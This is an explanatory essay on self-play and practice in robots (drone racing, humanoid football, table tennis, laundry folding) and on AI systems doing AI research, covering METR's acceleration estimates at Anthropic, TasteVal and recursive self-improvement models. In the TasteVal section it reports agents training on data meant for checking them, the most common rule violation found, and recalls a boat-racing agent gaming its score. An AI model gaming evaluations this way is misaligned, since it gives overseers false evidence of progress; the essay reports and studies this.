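*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that races through seven gates using only its own camera and motion sensors. Swift's reward depended mainly on how much closer each step brought it to the next gate, much like the progress bonus that would have stopped OpenAI's boat from circling. The first round of training, in simulation, took 50 minutes on one workstation. The researchers then flew Swift around the real track for about 50 seconds and recorded how its motion differed from the simulation and how far off its position estimates were. They added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained Swift further.

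Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week, and it set the fastest time. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision.

The real flight data made a large difference. In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or sensor noise, neither a policy trained in a simpler simulator nor one trained with randomised physics could finish a lap. A second round of corrections changed lap times by only about 0.02 seconds, so the first round had already produced nearly all the improvement available from this source.

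Swift is evidence about moving from simulation to hardware, but not about self-play. It had no information about its opponent and took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. It could also fail if the lighting changed, and it had not learned to recover from a crash, which human pilots can sometimes do.

### One-on-one football

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues at DeepMind combined randomised physics with self-play to train a humanoid 51 centimetres tall, with 20 joints, to play one-on-one football. The robot first learned two skills separately, getting up, with target poses from a hand-written routine, and scoring against an opponent that fell over almost immediately. A single network then played against earlier versions of itself, imitating whichever skill suited the situation until its results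 passed a set level.

Self-play failed without the separate skills. When the researchers rewarded only goals, the simulated robots learned to roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg. When the researchers added other rewards and a penalty for being on the ground, the robots got up and stood still.

In each practice game, the simulator changed the floor friction, joint alignment and sensor delay, and attached up to half a kilogram to the 3.5-kilogram robot. It also pushed the robot every one to three seconds. Robots that trained without these disturbances fell over every step or two on the real pitch and could not score. In one exercise, robots that trained with the disturbances got up and kicked the ball in all 50 real trials and scored in 58% of them, compared with 70% in simulation. The learned policy also walked almost three times as fast as a scripted controller for the same robot.

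The robots learned some tactics that nobody had programmed, such as moving between an opponent and their own goal before approaching the ball. In a simulated test against six fixed opponents, agents trained by self-play did slightly better than agents trained against those same six. Playing against a changing opponent therefore seems to have taught the self-play agents something more general than how to beat particular players.

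### Skild AI's 140 simulated years

In September 2026 the robotics company Skild AI announced a much longer football training run. According to *Physical Self-Play* (Skild AI, 2026), the company's model practised against recent versions of itself for 140 simulated years, with scoring as the only objective. It learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball and tackle. The company then transferred the policy to a real humanoid robot. Takahashi (2026), in *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer*, reports that passing began to appear in early games with four players.

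Skild AI's announcement is the company's own account, with videos but almost no measurements. It omits match scores, win rates, the number of real matches the robot played and how often it fell. It does not explain how the transfer worked or compare the robot with one trained differently. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026) notes that the announcement also leaves out the computing budget and the elapsed training time. The announcement is some evidence that the policy can run on a real humanoid, but little evidence of how well the robot plays. Skild AI itself says robot football is far below human level, although Smith (2026), in *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*, reports that two full teams of humanoids have now played a match.

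The single objective applied only to the last stage of training. The underlying model, S1, had already learned from human videos and from people controlling robots. It then practised dribbling and kicking in drills, each with its own reward and a human example to follow, according to Humanoids Daily. DeepMind's robots also had to learn separate skills before self-play was useful.

### Table tennis

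*From Hitter to Player* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides much better measurements of what self-play adds. A humanoid robot first learned to return balls from a simulated launcher to a chosen spot. Two simulated copies then rallied with each other, aiming at random spots. After this practice, the robot returned more balls and placed them more accurately than one that had spent the same extra time with the launcher.

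The researchers then froze the network that played the strokes, and a second network learned through self-play where to aim. In simulation it beat three simple rules, although both sides played their strokes with identical networks:

| Opponent's rule for aiming | Points won by the self-taught network |
|---|---|
| Always the centre | 89% |
| A random spot | 82% |
| The spot farthest from the other player | 73% |

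On the real robot, the complete system beat one recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. It relied on external equipment to track the ball and the player, and its model of the ball ignored spin, which a stronger opponent could exploit.

Sony AI's robot Ace plays at a far higher level. It is a custom arm with eight joints. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team measured each joint's movement and delay and built these into the simulator. Gizmodo reports that Ace won three of its first five matches against elite players but lost both matches against professionals. Those matches took place in April 2025. A year later, Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reported that Ace had beaten seven of eight professionals at least once, including the woman ranked 26th in the world. Some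 of these matches were internal tests without external umpires.

Better practice data, some of it from people, contributed to this improvement. Sony AI added shots from Ace's matches to its simulated training and used the new data to improve its models of the ball's flight and bounce. Ace therefore had to face stronger players to get examples of stronger play. A Go program can play copies of itself, but Ace needed professionals to volunteer their time. Engineers also enlarged the networks, added a reward for anticipating the ball and fitted more powerful motors, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice.

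Ace may also have taught people something. According to Nature Asia, the former Olympic player Kinjiro Nakamura had thought one of its shots was impossible, but after seeing Ace play it, he believed that humans could too.

### Learning on real hardware

Practice at Skild AI's scale would be very slow outside a simulator. A hundred robots running without a pause would need 1.4 years to complete 140 years of play, or 2.8 years if they spent half their time charging or under repair. DeepMind's humanoids completed about two and a half years of simulated practice in ten days of computing, but on the real pitch they ran for only 5 to 10 minutes per battery charge.

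A robot that practises on real hardware has to learn from far fewer attempts. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that practises on real hardware after learning from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. The model, also called π\*0.6, receives camera images and a written instruction, and controls a pair of robot arms.

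After each attempt, a person marks it as a success or a failure. A second network learns to predict L, the number of steps left until success, with a large penalty for failure. Before the system rescales these predictions, the advantage of a stretch of N steps is

A = L(before) − L(after) − N

Suppose the network predicts 60 remaining steps and, ten steps later, predicts 40. Then A = 60 − 40 − 10 = 10, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the prediction. The system labels a stretch "positive" if A exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. It trains the model on both kinds of stretch, then asks it for "positive" actions when the robot is working. This lets the model learn from poor attempts without copying them.

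| Task | Practice on real robots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without human corrections | Over 90% success after one round; 50% more items folded per hour after two |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections | Output per hour fell at first, then reached twice its starting level |
| Folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections | 97% success, from a starting position in which the robot had often failed |

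Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding varied laundry. The collar test allowed 200 seconds per attempt, so its 1,200 practice attempts would have taken at most 67 hours of folding. These results are strong evidence that a robot can improve quickly through real practice once demonstrations have made it fairly competent.

Each round started again from the original pre-trained model, using all the data collected for the task so far. Amin and colleagues found that this helped to avoid drift over repeated rounds. It also meant that no single network had to keep learning indefinitely.

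### Resetting, repairs and judging success

A simulator can restore the starting position instantly, but in a real laundry test someone has to put the shirt back after every attempt. People also reset the scene for π\*0.6, judged its work and sometimes took control to correct mistakes. Other models might take over some of these tasks, but an unreliable judge can make an agent worse, as happened in GameBoyWorlds.

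Physical damage also restricts what a robot can try. Haarnoja and colleagues found that forceful kicks and strides broke the gears in their robots' knees, so they added a penalty for high forces during training. They also fitted bumpers and regularly repaired loose hip joints. Their simulator treated the motors as ideal, but the real robots' behaviour depended heavily on battery charge.

π\*0.6 mostly explored small variations on what it already did, with human corrections helping it past harder mistakes. This works when the demonstrations already contain a reasonable method, but it makes the discovery of a completely different one less likely. Random moves in Go can lead to such discoveries because a lost game breaks nothing.

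### Has any robot found its own tasks?

People set every task that these robots have learned. Tackling and shielding the ball were new behaviours, but they served the goal that Skild AI chose. S1 can attempt an unfamiliar task after seeing one video, but a person chooses the video. Physical Intelligence chose the laundry, box and coffee tasks, and tuned a specialised version of its model for each.

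SIMA 2 can practise tasks that another model proposes, but only in virtual worlds, including generated ones. A robot doing the same would need a way to reject dangerous tasks before trying them and a reliable judge of the results. If the robot practised in a simulator first, Sutton's objection to simulators would also apply.

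## AI systems that do AI research

Robots wear out, and someone has to reset the objects they handle after every attempt. AI research avoids these problems because most of its experiments are programs, which AI models can already write and run. It is also the activity that I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on.

At an AI company, a model may suggest a change to a training method, write the code for an experiment and report the results. The company uses the changes that work to train its next model, which then helps with the next round of research. AlphaGo Zero's loop was similar, in that search found better moves and training built them into the network. But AlphaGo Zero produced games and did not change its training procedure, φ, which people had written. A research agent produces changes to φ, as DiscoRL did inside an outer loop that people designed. At an AI company, the research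 department is the outer loop, and models now do part of the department's work.

| | AlphaGo Zero | AI research in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of each round | Games | Changes to data, code and training methods |
| Test of success | The rules of Go | Benchmarks, experiments and researchers' judgement |
| Time per trial | About 80 seconds a game | Minutes to months |
| Role of people | Fixed the method in advance | Set goals, check work and decide what to train |

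### Is progress getting faster?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

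The public part of the calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that its internal models don't fit that pattern.

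Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models. A new type of model can speed up progress even if people do all the research. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

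Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

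Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling, so it matters whether the speed-up from AI is slightly under or slightly over that. In August the company's public risk report described the speed-up as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the report. METR (2026), in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment,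 thinks the company has probably crossed it already.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic presents this estimate as one of several measurements that would let the public follow what happens inside AI companies.

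IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to complete autonomy. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it with complete autonomy.

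The rise since February is too large to dismiss as a quirk of the scale, but Claude rated its own role, and a share of tasks doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. A speed-up of 2 would also require faster work on the remaining tasks.

The same arithmetic limits the benefit of writing code faster. If coding takes half of a project's time, even instant coding can only double the project's speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. Some of the extra code may also be less valuable, because researchers can now test ideas they would once have skipped. METR researcher Thomas Kwa still argues that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff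 contribute each day plausibly means individual researchers are more than twice as productive, though some colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use AI. According to Patel, the tenth who use it most increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This shows they find the agents useful, but spending doesn't measure what their research produces.

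### Choosing the next experiment

A company with fast programmers still has to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models make such decisions, separately from how well they program. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use one graphics chip for up to 40 hours.

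Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret them. The best human attempt at each task became the standard for comparison:

multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed

Both times are for reaching the same score, normally the worse of the two final scores. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2.

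The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, and the expert's pay accounted for most of the difference. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months since then.

The quality of the final result improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold at once because scores often rise slowly late in an attempt, so a model that is only slightly better may reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. TasteVal is strong evidence that models can save experimental compute on well-defined problems, but weaker evidence that they find much better solutions.

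To check how original the models' solutions were, Jaffe and Sherburn had another model search the literature and classify 540 of them. Most of the more efficient attempts combined known methods, and some changed one of those methods substantially. None contained a structural component new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts. The human experts didn't invent one either. Of their solutions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a known method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and compute to invent and develop a new method.

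### Choosing what to study

TasteVal gives the model a problem, but a research leader also has to decide which problems and proposals deserve attention. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose one proposal from each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with expert judgements 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so even the best model may have been little better than chance.

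But TASTE measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to find out which were better. A model with unusual but sound judgement would score badly. TasteVal did run the experiments its models chose. The two tests also cover different skills, so a model could be excellent at deciding what to try next on a given problem but poor at choosing the problem.

### Why research feedback is slower and less certain

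A finished game of Go has a definite winner, but the result is a noisy guide to any single move because a player can win despite making mistakes. AlphaGo Zero could average out this noise over 4.9 million games in three days. A research programme can rarely run so many trials.

TasteVal prices one chip at $2.50 an hour. At that price, 4.9 million experiments of one chip-hour each would cost about $12 million, which a large company could afford. If each experiment needed 1,000 chips for a day, they would cost about $294 billion. Companies therefore test most ideas on small models, but a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

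Repeating an experiment can also give a different result, because training starts from random weights and involves other chance effects. To measure this variation, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each. They estimate that even a perfect forecaster would miss a result by at least a fifth of the typical change from one experiment to the next. The best human researchers measured the variation at the start and later ignored any improvement that was smaller. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could have mistaken chance variation for progress.

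TasteVal's feedback is also unusually fast and reliable, since scoring usually takes under ten minutes and the practice score closely predicts the final one. When the researchers hid the scoring method and withheld the practice score in four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older Claude model's fell by a similar proportion. The samples are small, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the score available. Still, the drop is a reason for caution in applying the headline result to ordinary research, where people often have to invent their own measure of progress.

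Any measure they invent can fail as the boat-race score did. An agent might improve its result by training on the data meant for checking it, which was the most common rule violation in TasteVal. The researchers designed the tasks and prompts to discourage cheating and had another model audit each attempt. The auditing model found no violations in the official submissions of four leading models. That is encouraging, but a company that automated research would need equally reliable checks on much less clearly defined problems.

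METR has a similar problem when it measures companies. Anthropic's models are approaching the top scores on many of the benchmarks in the index, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Surveying staff is not a reliable alternative. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to estimate how much AI speeds them up.

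### When each gain makes the next one faster

In self-play on Hex, each further 500 Elo points took ten times as much compute, so progress did not speed up. Better AI systems that do AI research might overcome similar increases in compute if they got faster as the problems got harder.

In a simple model, efficiency is the amount of AI research that a fixed set of chips can do, and r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

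If r = 2, each doubling of efficiency requires total effort to grow by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41. The next doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much work as the last one. The researchers are now twice as fast, so they finish it in 1.41/2, or 0.71, of the time. If r = 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much work and therefore twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

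| r | Extra work for the next doubling | Length of successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If r stayed at 2, the model would fit infinitely many doublings into 41 months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, but the model can't predict when. Past data are a poor guide to r because companies were hiring researchers and buying chips at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

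Research also needs compute for experiments, and faster thinking doesn't supply it. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and compute matter equally:

research speed = √(labour × compute for experiments)

With a fixed number of chips, doubling the labour now makes research only 1.41 times as fast. When r = 2, this speedup exactly offsets the extra work, so every doubling takes 12 months. The limit on compute raises the r needed for acceleration from 1 to 2. Better algorithms might lower it again by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Companies can also buy more chips, but factories and power stations take time to build.

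Cotra uses the formula to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers at Anthropic. Better algorithms are one source of progress, and larger training runs are another. If algorithms account for all the acceleration, they must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times as fast once she allows for uncertainty. With the same compute, that takes 4 to 9 times as much labour (2² to 3²). She raises this to about 10 because researchers have already made the easier improvements. Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure, about 12, but METR's criticism of the earlier survey is a reason not to treat this as confirmation.

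The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If labour accounted for two-thirds of research speed, the same calculation would give about 3 to 5 times as much labour before the final adjustment, or 8 to 27 times as much if it accounted for one-third. Cotra considers the figure very uncertain.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the 3-month trend from TasteVal into an existing model of AI progress. The model's estimated chance that better research judgement alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill in frontier research grows as fast as skill on their tasks. If the trend in final quality matters more than the saving in compute, the forecast should change less.

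### Will AI research follow mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. His argument starts from the mathematical proofs of 2026. He grants that models rarely ask important new questions, but argues that this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a proof that adds no understanding may be of little use to them. An AI company mainly wants a training method that works, and can use one without knowing why it works.

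Patel also thinks that many advances in AI come from persistence and combining known ideas. He cites his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, who argues that people could have invented the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, two years earlier. The solutions in TasteVal support this view, since people and models both did well mostly by combining existing methods. But the transformer example relies on hindsight. A researcher in 2015 would have had many other plausible combinations to test and would not have known which one deserved a large experiment. Lean can reject a bad proof with little computation, but an AI company may have to train a large model before it learns that an idea fails.

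In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers in September what technical obstacle could still prevent superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, pointed to models' uneven abilities. He said a new model impresses people at first, but is then limited because its judgement is weaker and it doesn't check its own work. A model that writes far more code than a person therefore doesn't make that person 100 times as productive. Schulman thought this cycle might repeat more often than people expect.

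METR's later findings don't contradict Schulman, because a doubling of progress is far from an explosion. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. If Schulman is right, models' weak judgement should become such a bottleneck once they do most of the programming.

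Beren Millidge of Zyphra, which develops open AI models, described a future in which models excel at everything in their benchmarks and practice environments but never generalise well beyond them. Skills that robots learn in simulation often transfer poorly to the real world, and in this future the same problem would affect all kinds of work. Millidge considered this outcome unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation.

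Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten, questioned the assumption that an AI slightly better than every human researcher would lead to rapid takeoff once a company ran a million copies. The copies might perfect today's combination of transformers and reinforcement learning, but the best possible learner might work quite differently. Further progress would then depend on inventing a new kind of learner, and TasteVal found no inventions, even of a single component.
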